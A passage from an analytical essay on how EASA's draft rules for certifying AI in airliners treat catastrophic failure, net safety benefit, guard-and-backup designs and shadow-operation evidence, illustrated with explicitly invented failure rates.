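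The AI in that section's invented example prevented more disasters than it caused, but its own failures were catastrophic, so its net safety benefit would not relax the requirements it had to meet. The 2025 draft rules would not allow it at all. According to the terms of reference in EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, those rules are based on the 2024 concept paper, so ideas that appeared only in Issue 03 would probably need a further proposal.

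Most of the functions that mattered in the best-known emergencies would not qualify for this relief. The lives of everyone aboard would have depended on a controller that steered United 232 with its engines, or on a system with authority to choose between LaGuardia and the Hudson. The relief would go to functions such as warning of traffic or helping with a routine diversion, where AI may well improve safety but crews already have procedures.

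Developers could try to bring a more ambitious system within the limit by adding a verified guard and backup. An error by the AI would then cause only a switch to the backup, so the AI's failure would be less than catastrophic. But the guard relies on a model of the aircraft that damage can make wrong, so this argument is weaker in the emergencies that justified using the AI.

The case for a last-resort system is stronger, because it would take over only aircraft that were otherwise almost certain to crash. EASA could extend the reasoning it accepted for Autoland by requiring the strictest assurance for the trigger and less for the learned controller it activates.

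Somebody still has to demonstrate the benefit. Issue 03 allows for "shadow operations", in which an AI runs during real flights without controlling anything, and engineers compare its decisions with the crew's. A thousand airliners would provide about 3.3 million hours of data a year, which would be good evidence of how often the AI would do something dangerous on an ordinary flight. But at the invented rate of one unforeseen emergency in a million hours, the fleet would encounter only about three a year.

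Those three would be hard to interpret, because once the crew had turned left, nobody could observe what would have happened if the AI had turned right. A simulator could estimate the result of choosing a different airport fairly well. It would be much less reliable if the AI would have tested how a damaged aircraft responded, because the AI's next decision would have depended on the result.

EASA's exclusion of catastrophic failures is therefore a sensible first rule for airliners, because the evidence is weak and not because the possible benefit is small. With the same invented numbers, if the AI loses the aircraft in one emergency in five, as its developers claim, approving it saves two aircraft in every 10 million hours. If it loses the aircraft in four emergencies in five, approving it destroys four more over the same period. Going further than EASA's rule would save aircraft on average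 only if the regulator thought the developers' claim more than twice as likely to be true as the worse rate.

That is a far lower demand than 95 per cent confidence, and a reasonable person might consider it met after seeing an AI perform well in many difficult, independently chosen emergencies. But neither the NPA's rules nor the net safety benefit lets a regulator act on such a judgment for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, so for those the AI must meet the ordinary standard or not be given command.
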